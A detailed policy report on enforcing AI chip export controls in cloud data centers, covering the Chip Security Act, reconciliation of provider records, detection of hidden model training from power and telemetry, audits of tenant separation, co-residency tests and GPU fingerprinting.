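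None of the agent's measurements would contradict a false figure. When a covered company takes over a bank's GPUs, the compute zone, signal delay and serial numbers stay the same. Utilization might rise, and its pattern could suggest model training, but a bank can train models too. The container names might contain a clue, but the tenant chooses them. Tech Policy Press makes the same point about location, noting that a GPU in Singapore may run cloud services for a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

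The limit also does little to keep an operator within the law. A provider with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to a single covered company and stay within Nvidia's limit. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 77.6 million, more than six times the amount that requires a license under the November 2026 rule. The limit looks more like the 50 percent test that BIS applies under its 2023 rule, although that test concerns one customer's share and Nvidia's limit apparently covers all Chinese customers together.

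The sellers' warning against any Chinese business is stricter than the law, which still lets a covered company rent a few servers without a license. Sellers probably give this warning because refusing every provider with Chinese customers saves them from counting TPP or deciding whether to add separate customers together. A false claim to have no Chinese customers is also easier to disprove, since one invoice to a company in Beijing is enough, while disproving a false percentage requires the complete accounts. To prove that it has no Chinese customers, an operator still has to show a full customer list and identify whoever is behind each reseller.

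Operators have strong reasons to get around either condition. Chinese technology groups have been the largest clients of data centers in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. An operator could keep a Chinese client by signing the contract with a newly formed local company.

### The Chip Security Act

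Congress is considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

- Within one year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits.
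- By the same deadline, Commerce must issue a rule that makes companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.
- Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and may require them up to two years after that.
- Commerce may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but does not have to.

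The version from May 2025 set 180 days for the first two of these steps. Under the current text, a law enacted in December 2026 might not lead to stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030. The basic requirement applies when somebody ships or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they change hands again.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July and that a Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46 the same month. Rehman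 expected a final text in December.

The bill addresses diversion to forbidden places, so a GPU that stays in Malaysia but is used by a company in Shenzhen would pass every check the bill requires. The optional record of end users comes closest to covering who uses a chip, but Commerce would have to compile it from what exporters and data centers report unless it found another source.

### Arguments over mandatory tracking

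Supporters of the bill point to the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, with wide uncertainty. BIS has few inspectors, and automatic checks would give them leads to follow. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that BIS could approve more exports if it could tell where the chips went. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) also supports the bill, though GeoComply is a location-technology company and would presumably profit from it.

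The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it, but the demonstration on H100s supports him on feasibility. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, since nobody has shown how often the checks would raise false alarms across millions of chips, or how well the keys would withstand a government's attempts to copy them.

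Critics fear that attackers could exploit any tracking function, or that it could become a way to disable chips remotely. The bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. A signed answer to a random number reveals little about a customer's work. Fleet Intelligence reveals far more, because its continuous record of power and utilization can show Nvidia when a laboratory is training a model and when its machines are idle. A legal requirement for signal-delay checks would therefore intrude less on privacy than the monitoring that Nvidia reportedly already demands of its partners.

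Foreign buyers may not make that distinction. In 2025 the Chinese government required Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, Beijing cited claims that the H20 could reveal its location and be shut down remotely, and Nvidia disputed them. Nvidia could lose a lot of business over such suspicions. Chinese customers have reportedly ordered more than 6 million of its export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 cards, at least twice as many as it could make in 2027.

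Nvidia profits when a data center with Chinese tenants expands, which limits how far a regulator can rely on it as a verifier. A monitoring tool that counts GPUs but does not identify tenants lets Nvidia avoid learning who they are. The November 2026 rule makes that ignorance less useful to a supplier. Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The committee can demand better customer files from data centers, but Nvidia would still have no allocation records to check them against.

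## Checking a provider's records against its hardware

Nvidia cannot see a provider's allocation records, but an auditor or a regulator with the right legal powers can ask for them. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposes a scheme of AI regulation based on records like these. It gives providers four jobs: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records of who uses how much hardware, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

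### What seemed feasible in 2024

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and compared these jobs with what providers could already do. They rated record keeping "highly feasible", because providers kept most of the records anyway. They also thought providers could measure how much computing a customer used. Providers could probably also verify the identity of large customers and tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). But they could not check a customer's code or data without reading it.

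The study describes two ways to estimate a customer's computing use. A theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the hours the customer had them and by an assumed utilization. An empirical estimate starts from measurements, such as operation counts from the chips, traffic between servers or power draw. By the theoretical method, 1,000 H200s running for 30 days at 40 percent of peak speed perform about 10²⁴ operations.

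Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁶ operations for a training run. In a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated that such a run would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. They counted fewer than a dozen actors who trained at that scale and expected providers to notice any of them.

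The November 2026 rule requires the same kinds of records for much smaller customers. Its threshold is 758 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so it is less than 2 percent of that number of H100s. Many more companies can afford to rent 758 chips, and many more providers can supply them. Biden's order had required companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters. Had the order not ended, officials could have compared those reports with a provider's own list.

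Heim and colleagues also find that customers can fake much of their identity information, but that altering the billing data on hardware and hours would be very difficult or impossible for them. They recommend guarding against dishonest providers with spot checks, a registry of chip sales, provider licenses and a whistleblower scheme.

### Six kinds of record

A provider could falsify every record in this table, so the contradiction has to come from somewhere else.

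| Record | Who could falsify it, and how | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | The provider, by leaving out machines or listing dummies | Suppliers' sales records, customs entries, a count on site |
| Allocation records | The provider's administrators, by editing the account or the times | The tenant's own notes of serial numbers and hours |
| Invoices | The provider alone, or with the customer's help | Bank transfers, the customer's accounts, tax filings |
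| Network configuration | The provider's administrators | Cables that an auditor traces, traffic that the auditor's own device measures |
| Access logs | The provider, by deleting entries; the customer, by disguising where it logs in from | Records of the internet carrier that serves the building |
| Power use | The provider, on its own rack meters | The electricity company's meter, an auditor's sensor on the cable |

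An honest tenant is the best source for checking a provider's allocation records. A bank that rents 100 GPUs, for example, can list their serial numbers, and an auditor who finds three of them recorded under another account for the same dates has found an error or a lie. But a covered company that rents through a shell company to hide its identity will confirm whatever the provider recorded.

Network configuration shows which servers could exchange data quickly, and therefore which could have worked on the same job. If two supposedly unrelated accounts share a fast private network, the connection needs an explanation.

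A provider can make later edits to these records detectable by having its software send the regulator a hash of the day's allocation log every night. A hash is a short code calculated from the log that changes if anyone alters a single character, and it does not show who the customers are. If the regulator demands the log a year later, it can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one it received. This catches a provider that rewrites its records once an investigation starts, but not one that enters a false name on the first day, because the hash would still match.

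### Reconciling 720,000 GPU-hours

An auditor can also check whether the records agree with one another. Take a hall with 1,000 H200s over a month of 30 days:

| | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 1,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days | 720,000 |
| Hours on customers' invoices | 610,000 |
| Hours in the idle and maintenance logs | 60,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

One GPU provides 720 hours in the month, so the missing 50,000 hours equal about 69 GPUs running nonstop. There may be an innocent explanation, such as free trials, the provider's own use of some GPUs, or refunds after an outage. The provider should have documents for each of these, and the auditor can subtract the documented hours from the gap.

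A monthly total doesn't show how many GPUs were running during the missing 50,000 GPU-hours. If 69 GPUs ran all month, they had about 1.1 million aggregate TPP, or 9 percent of the amount that requires a license. But 758 GPUs would use the same number of GPU-hours in 66 hours, and on a literal reading of the November 2026 rule, a covered company that had them for one long weekend would have exceeded the threshold. The auditor therefore has to reconcile the hall's records hour by hour, which is possible because allocation records contain start and end times.

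The 60,000 idle and maintenance hours need checking too, since a provider could log a secret customer's use as repairs. Power meters on each rack could show whether those hours were logged truthfully, if the auditor controls the meters, but the electricity bill for the whole hall can't. An H200 draws up to 700 watts under heavy load. If an idle one draws about 100 watts, 60,000 idle hours take 6 megawatt-hours, and 60,000 working hours take up to 42. The whole hall, at roughly 10 kilowatts per server, could use 900 megawatt-hours in the month, and normal variation in the paying customers' work would hide a difference of 36.

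The calculation also depends on the figure of 1,000 GPUs. If the provider leaves 69 GPUs out of its inventory, the calculated capacity falls to 670,320 hours. The invoices and logs add up to 670,000 hours, so the gap shrinks to 320. The auditor therefore has to take the number of GPUs from the suppliers' sales records and check it with a sample on site, as an inspector would at Megaspeed.

A provider with a covered customer can deceive the auditor more easily by recording the customer's usage under a shell company's account. Suppose the customer uses 400 of the GPUs this way all month. The shell is invoiced for 288,000 GPU-hours and pays, the allocation records contain its account number, and the meters show 400 busy GPUs. Reconciliation detects missing GPU-hours, so it does not catch this deception, in which all the totals match and only the customer's name is false.

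To find the false name, the auditor needs traces of the real user, such as login addresses, the source of the money, or data transfers. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the traffic into and out of a cluster and sometimes bill for it. A company that trains a model has to bring in its data and will probably want to take the finished weights away. A two-person firm in Singapore that regularly sends hundreds of gigabytes to a network in Shenzhen is a good lead. The user can route the transfer through a rented server in a third country, but then the auditor can ask who rents that server.

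### Working out what the machines were doing

Another approach is to ignore the customer names in the records and infer from measurements what a GPU was working on. Most of the November 2026 rule applies to renting GPUs to a covered company whether the company trains a model or runs one, so the type of work usually doesn't matter. But measurements can expose false records, such as when GPUs listed as under repair are training a model. A small trading company that trains a large model for six weeks also deserves a closer look.

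Heim and Egan describe the network traffic a provider might see during training and inference. During training, thousands of chips exchange updates in regular bursts, and little traffic leaves the cluster. During inference, answers go out to many internet addresses, and traffic often drops at night, when fewer users are awake.

In 2024, the evidence that software could recognize such patterns was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that identified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They warned that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. The accuracy figure also did not come from tests on users who were trying to avoid detection.

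Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, directly tested whether hidden training can be detected. In 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, they recorded nine of the chip's built-in measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work and missing about 1 percent of the training.

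Even those low error rates would produce many false accusations. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, 10 of whom are secretly training models, and the same rates apply per customer. The classifier would flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 30 innocent customers, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The most effective ones came from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The improved classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of these when it had not seen them before. It caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several GPUs. That result is more relevant to a customer with hundreds of GPUs, although the researchers tested no more than eight at a time.

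These results assume that the readings are genuine. A tenant who controls only its own software may be unable to change what the provider reads from the chip, but the provider can invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore measured from outside the chip, using a current sensor clamped around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models not in its training data.

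Training is recognizable mainly by the optimizer update, when the software changes the model's weights. During the update, the chip waits for data from memory and its power draw dips. The most effective disguise updated only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip. The four disguises they tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the full model.

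An auditor with the provider's logs may be able to detect undeclared training without knowing what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on a single H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would set off more than 100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate.

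The monitor's weak point is the sample of honest work it learns from, because somebody has to record that sample on the provider's machines. The alarm level was set from 340 five-second windows of this work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the sample, a minute and a half, the monitor missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. It also raised no alarm during declared work, so an auditor would have had no reason to suspect the monitor.

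Putting a sensor on every GPU would be costly and would need the provider's permission. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the use of a single power meter for the whole facility. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall at the same rate. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Varying the amount of work in each cycle was the most effective disguise, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. A full day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of these disguised runs. Small-scale tests suggest that the disguise would also nearly double the computing needed, or more.

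All of this data came from a simulated data center in which one job took 90 percent of the computing power, whereas a cloud provider's hall may have dozens of tenants. The shell company's 400 GPUs would be harder to pick out among 600 others, some of which might also be training. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Ansari expects the two to look more alike as developers spend more computing on inference and find better ways to adapt finished models. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model has to generate many answers before the software can reward the good ones. The distinction also doesn't help verify the rule's exception for recommender systems. Companies train those too, so an auditor would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a chatbot.

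### Use split across accounts, providers and sites

A customer can also split its computing so that no single record looks large. Reuel and colleagues list this as an open problem and mention splits across accounts, providers and clusters. How hard a split is to detect depends on what the parts still have in common.

Several accounts at one provider are easiest to link if they work on the same model. Their servers have to exchange data, so the network configuration or the traffic itself reveals the connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements at network switches as well as on chips. An auditor's device on a switch could show which servers are exchanging data. If the accounts run separate jobs, there may be no traffic between them to detect.

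A company with several data centers can likewise detect a job that spans them, because it manages all the sites. Heim and colleagues call this relatively straightforward. In 2024 they also assumed that training a large model required chips in the same place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that need much less communication between chips and might let developers train large models across distant sites over slower connections. If so, a customer could also spread a training run over several providers.

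Heim and colleagues argued that few customers would split their work among providers to stay below a threshold. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above what the current generation needs, a developer of the next would have to use more than ten very large providers, and there were hardly that many. The argument fails when the threshold is 12 million TPP. A covered company could stay below it while using 10,000 H200s by renting about 715 from each of 14 providers, and each provider would need only 90 servers.

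The 2026 threshold does prevent developers from evading it by moving a training run between providers. Under a limit on total operations, a developer can train for a month at one provider, continue at the next and stay below the limit at both. This is why Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record the speed of the hardware as well as the total operations. Aggregate TPP measures speed, so a customer that moves a job requiring 800 H200s from provider to provider exceeds the threshold at each.

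In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are optimistic about catching workloads split across providers. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider correctly classifying the work on its own machines. If one provider mistakes its part of a training run for inference, nobody may connect it with the other parts.

These two classifiers and Kimpson's monitor identify a type of work, not a user, so two companies that train similar models on the same hardware may look alike. The simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham points to one possible way to link accounts. In many large training runs, every chip waits for the slowest one before the next step, so one slow part delays the whole run. If two accounts train the same model in this way, their timing should shift together, while the timing of unrelated jobs should not. Nobody appears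 to have tested this on real accounts, and it would not work if the accounts trained separate models or rarely exchanged results.

### What providers would have to share

Someone has to combine providers' records to detect a customer who splits its computing among them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* suggests that the government run a program for providers to share information, and argues that there are few companies to monitor. Few companies run the giant clusters it discusses, but the number of providers with 90 servers is not small.

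The records most useful for this purpose are also commercially sensitive. A competitor could use a list of large customers and the hardware each one rents to decide whom to approach and what to offer. Competition law restricts rivals from sharing such records because they could use them to divide up the market or keep prices high. Heim and colleagues mention antitrust but leave the legal analysis to others. They expect little effect on competition because their scheme covers only the largest providers and customers, but a lower threshold undermines that assumption.

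Heim and Egan propose two solutions to the problem. In the first, providers send information only to the government, which does not share it with their competitors. A regulator could then add up a customer's TPP across all its providers. In the second, the government collects totals for each region every six months, which could reveal a sudden rise in small rentals from China.

Their other proposal is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' registration numbers with a secret key and sends the result to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't matter, so a number on both lists ends up as the same code. Neither provider can read the codes that don't match.

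The method compares only the customers that providers list. Heim and Egan would have the lists include customers close to the threshold, with providers setting warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of it. A covered company that rents 700 H200s from each of five providers would be listed, because it is at 92 percent of the threshold with each. If it instead rented 300 from each of 12 providers, it would be at only 40 percent with each and would not be listed, despite having 3,600 chips and 57 million aggregate TPP in total. The method would also miss a company that rents through shell companies, unless each provider had traced its customer to the same parent.

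Confidentiality rules would complicate both proposals. Providers would have to state in their terms of service what usage data they collect and how they use it. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the European Union's protect people more strictly than companies. A corporate customer's name and chip count may therefore raise few privacy problems, but its owners' names and its staff's login records are personal data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report on customers in allied countries to those countries' governments, which could share some of the information with the US government.

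Even a complete exchange of records might reveal nothing illegal, since rentals below the threshold at unconnected providers need no license. But BIS would learn how much the customer rents in total and could use that to decide whether to impose a license requirement by notice.

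## Auditing the separation between tenants

A provider's allocation records are evidence of who used a GPU only if no other account could reach it. Suppose the records for the Malaysian site list 400 H200s under X, a covered company, and another 400 under a trading firm. By those records, X has 6.33 million aggregate TPP. If the provider has also connected X to the trading firm's servers, X can use 12.67 million, even though every line of the records is accurate. The provider could also lend X the trading firm's GPUs for a few hours each night and take them back before morning without writing a new record.

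Barriers between tenants should make both of these impossible, but the provider controls most of them. The barriers also don't stop the trading firm from giving X a password to the firm's machines. An audit of separation can therefore show which accounts were able to use a chip, but not who was using those accounts.

### How providers keep tenants apart

On an AI cluster, the barriers depend on what the provider rents out. The times in this table are rough.

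| Arrangement | What separates the tenants | What the provider can change remotely | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole servers | Each tenant has its own machines, and network settings keep them apart | Wipe a server, reinstall it and move it to another tenant's network | Tens of minutes |
| Virtual machines with whole GPUs | The hypervisor, and a hardware unit that limits each GPU to its own tenant's memory | Stop one virtual machine, reset its GPUs and attach them to another | A few minutes |
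| Partitioned GPUs | Divisions of memory and computing cores inside the chip | Delete the partitions and create new ones, once the jobs on them have stopped | Seconds |
| Partitioned high-speed network | Lists of which servers may exchange data | Add a server to a second tenant's list | Seconds to minutes |

The high-speed network matters most for large training runs, because it lets hundreds of servers work on one job. In InfiniBand, a common type of network for AI clusters, management software gives each server a list of the partitions it belongs to, and servers with no partition in common cannot exchange data. Nvidia's GPUs also have direct links to one another inside a server, and the provider's software has to divide those links when two tenants share an eight-GPU server.

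Renting out whole servers gives the strongest separation, because tenants share no processor or memory. But the provider can let a second tenant into a server without reinstalling it, by leaving the first tenant's software running and adding the server to the second tenant's network. This takes about a minute. Most servers also contain a small separate computer through which the provider's staff can restart or reinstall the machine while a tenant is renting it.

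Physical separation takes much longer to change than separation in software. If covered customers' servers are in a locked cage with their own switches and no cable to the rest of the hall, a technician has to enter the cage to connect them, and an auditor can photograph the cables. Operators therefore have a good reason to separate covered customers physically as well as in software.

### What standard cloud audits examine

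Large providers already pay for audits that cover tenant separation. SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services that its agencies use. C5 is a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

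| Audit | Who examines the provider | Period | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm that the provider hires | Usually 3 to 12 months | A detailed report, normally confidential |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body that the provider hires | A three-year certificate with yearly visits | A short certificate that states its scope |
| FedRAMP | An approved assessor, whom the provider normally hires | Traditionally a full assessment, then yearly tests and monthly reports | A file for government agencies |
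| C5, Type 2 | An auditor that the provider hires | Usually 6 to 12 months | A detailed report, normally for customers |

SOC 2 and C5 also have a Type 1 version, in which the auditor examines the design of the provider's controls as of one date but does not test whether they worked over time.

In a Type 2 audit, the provider describes its controls and the auditor tests them. For tenant separation, the auditor might read the network design, inspect the settings of a few servers and check whether each of 25 sampled network changes had a ticket and an approval. Suppose the provider made 10,000 such changes in a year, and 40 of them connected X to capacity that the records list under someone else. A random sample of 25 would include at least one of the 40 about 10 percent of the time. Even then, the auditor would probably find nothing wrong, because a manager who wants to hide X's access can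 approve the ticket.

FedRAMP comes closest to testing this separation directly. Its guidance on penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, includes attempts to get from one tenant's environment into another's. These attempts can reveal security flaws, but a failed attempt shows only that the barriers held that day against someone the provider wanted to keep out.

These audits don't normally name commercial customers or link a customer to a chip's serial number. A C5 report must state where the provider processes data and which country's law applies. FedRAMP requires an inventory of the system's components, but only for the part of the cloud that the approval covers. A GPU cloud that rents space in another company's building can leave the building operator's controls out of its SOC 2 report, so a reader has to request the operator's report separately.

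These limits make sense given the audits' purpose. A bank that stores its data in a cloud wants to know whether strangers can get at it, and the provider also wants to keep them out. Under export controls, the provider may itself want to let a second company use the machines, and an audit certificate is weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Tests for an export-control audit

No published standard appears to cover tenant separation for export-control purposes. The five tests below are a proposal based on gaps in existing audits, and they have not been tried together.

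1. Start from chips. The auditor picks serial numbers from the supplier's sales list and a random minute for each, then asks which account held the chip and which other accounts could reach it at that minute.
2. Measure what a covered customer can reach. From a machine on X's network, the auditor tries to contact every other server in the hall and adds up the TPP of those that answer. If X has 400 H200s on paper and 800 answer, the provider has to explain the other 400.
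3. Read the network settings at random times. The auditor copies them directly from the switches and compares them with the allocation records.
4. Examine every change that moved a server between accounts or put it in two partitions at once, and match it to an order and an invoice.
5. Rent GPUs under ordinary customer accounts without telling the provider. Some months later, the auditor asks for the allocation records and checks whether those rentals appear with the right chips and times.

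The third test is meant to detect nightly lending. If X has the trading firm's GPUs for two hours every night, the false settings are in place one-twelfth of the time. One reading at a random time would probably miss them, but 30 such readings over a month would have about a 93 percent chance (1 − (11/12)³⁰) of catching them at least once. This works only if the provider can't predict when the readings will happen and the switches report their real settings.

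The second test gives an upper limit, because a server that answers may still refuse to let X log in. Login records can narrow that down. The fifth test is the only one in which the auditor knows the right answer beforehand. It would expose careless records or records invented when an auditor asks for them, but a provider that keeps accurate records for everyone except X would pass.

The first four tests need the provider's cooperation, so an auditor can do little if the provider refuses. Tenants, however, can run some experiments from inside the machines they rent.

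### Testing for neighbors from inside

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) studied whether an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same physical machine as a chosen victim in Amazon's cloud, and then spy on the victim. The researchers used only what any customer could use. The virtual machines were ordinary ones without accelerators, and the smallest type cost 10 cents an hour.

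Ristenpart and colleagues first mapped how Amazon assigned internal network addresses. To test whether two virtual machines shared a physical machine, they compared the address of the management software each one ran under, which was the same for every tenant on a given machine. They then verified this check using the shared hard disk. One virtual machine sent a signal by reading heavily from the disk or not at all, and the other received it by timing its own reads. In 60 of 62 attempts between virtual machines that the address check had placed on the same machine, a five-bit message arrived without error. The other two attempts each had one wrong bit. They concluded that the address check had an effective false-positive rate of zero.

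Placing a virtual machine on the same physical machine as the victim's was also fairly easy. Starting 20 virtual machines within about five minutes of the victim's start put at least one on the victim's physical machine in 12 of 30 trials, or 40 percent. A slower approach, used against a large group of targets, achieved this for 141 of 1,686 public web servers.

An auditor could use a check like this to find out whether two accounts share hardware when the provider's records put them on different machines. But Ristenpart and colleagues pointed out that Amazon could have defeated the address check by hiding the management software, assigning addresses at random or giving each account its own virtual network. Cloud companies have since blocked most of the network-based methods.

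Methods that rely on shared hardware are harder to block. Ristenpart and colleagues also detected co-residency through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory shared by tenants on the same processor. They sent many requests to a web server on the target and checked whether their own cache access slowed down. *Detecting Compute Cloud Co-residency with Network Flow Watermarking Techniques* describes a method based on the shared network connection. One virtual machine disturbs its neighbor's traffic in a recognizable pattern, and someone who receives that traffic looks for the pattern. The paper reports confirming co-residency in less than 10 seconds, in tests that ranged from a local laboratory to commercial clouds.

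A tenant who has paid for an unshared machine has the opposite problem of showing that nobody else is using it. *HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) reports that NASA and Amazon spent seven months negotiating a cloud contract because they disagreed over NASA's right to inspect the hardware. The tool it presents lets the tenant check for other users without an inspection or the provider's help.

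With HomeAlone, all of the tenant's virtual machines on a server stop using a randomly chosen part of the cache, one-sixteenth of it in the experiments. One of them then measures whether anything else is active there. The management software always causes some activity, so a statistical classifier has to be trained on the activity that occurs when no other tenant is present. It uses 25 measurements, taken a few seconds apart, to determine whether another tenant is using the server.

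Zhang and colleagues tested this on their own server, with four friendly virtual machines and one intruder. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the tool detected a busy single-core intruder 84 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the program the intruder ran. It detected idle intruders less often, about 15 percent of the time for a Linux machine and 70 percent for a Windows machine. The measurements slowed the tenant's own programs by less than 5 percent.

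Repeating the test for 50 rounds would take roughly an hour and, by the statistical method that Zhang and colleagues suggest, would detect even the idle Linux machine about 95 percent of the time. That calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, which is doubtful for a machine that stays idle throughout.

HomeAlone could help an honest tenant discover that its provider had put another customer on its server. This would be useful evidence against an operator that secretly resells capacity. It has three weaknesses for export controls:

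- It detects a neighbor but does not identify it. The neighbor could be a covered company or a local school.
- The tenant has to run it. A shell company that lends its machines to X has no reason to.
- It assumes a neutral provider that does not try to disable the tool. Zhang and colleagues expected to catch mistakes and cost-cutting, and excluded an active cover-up.

The technology has also changed since 2011. The tool ran on a form of virtualization that let tenants see the physical addresses of their memory. Newer forms hide those addresses, although Zhang and colleagues expected the tool to work on them with small modifications. Neither they nor Ristenpart and colleagues tested GPUs. A job that runs mostly on GPUs may use the CPU's cache less than the programs in the experiment did, so the detection rates may not carry over.

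### Recognizing an individual chip

Tests for neighbors don't show which physical chip a tenant has. A provider's software can report any serial number to a virtual machine, but small manufacturing variations make each chip behave slightly differently, and a tenant can measure some of these differences.

Researchers first did this in a commercial cloud with FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure. Amazon rents them out and blocks access to their built-in identifiers. *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures* (Tian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) identified the boards by their memory instead. Memory cells lose their charge unless the system refreshes them, and some lose it faster than others. The researchers filled a region of memory with ones, left it unrefreshed for two minutes and recorded which bits had changed to zero.

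To compare two of these fingerprints, they divided the number of changed bits that both had in common by the number that appeared in either:

J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| ÷ |F₁ ∪ F₂|

Comparing two readings of the same board gave a result between 0.5 and 1, while comparing readings of different boards gave a result close to 0. The large gap makes mistakes unlikely.

Tian and colleagues rented cloud servers with one, two and eight FPGAs, each size 60 times in a row. The 660 fingerprints they took came from 86 different FPGAs. The experiment cost about $96. A customer who gave back one of the two smaller sizes and rented it again often had a 25 to 30 percent chance of getting the same board.

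The follow-up by Tian, Giechaskiel and colleagues, *Cloud FPGA Cartography using PCIe Contention*, corrected the earlier conclusion that Amazon never used the same boards for rentals of different sizes. It found boards that had appeared in more than one size. One had 419 changed bits the first time and 461 the second, and all 419 were among the 461, which gives a J of 0.91. An auditor can treat a matching fingerprint as strong evidence that two accounts had the same chip at different times. But as this correction shows, finding no match in a limited sample is only weak evidence that the provider keeps their hardware apart.

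The follow-up also identified which FPGAs shared a server. While one FPGA moved a lot of data over the connection to the server's processor, another measured its own transfer speed. If both used the same part of the server, that speed fell from over 3 gigabytes per second to less than 1. With 20 rented FPGAs, five repetitions gave identical results for all 400 combinations, and checking a pair took less than a minute. GPUs commonly use the same type of connection, so a tenant with four of a server's eight GPUs might be able to detect activity on the others. The experiments did not include GPUs, and traffic from other tenants can distort the measurement.

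*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website can help track a visitor's device by measuring speed differences between the parts of its GPU. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applied the idea to data-center chips. The goal was to identify a chip during a signal-delay check without relying on a secret key, which somebody with physical access might extract.

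In this method, the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed is the fingerprint. The order differs from chip to chip. It also depends on a number the verifier sends with each request, so an operator can't record one answer and replay it later. A run takes about 2.9 seconds.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through an online marketplace and ran the test ten times on each, with two different numbers. They used eight of the ten runs as the reference and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100).

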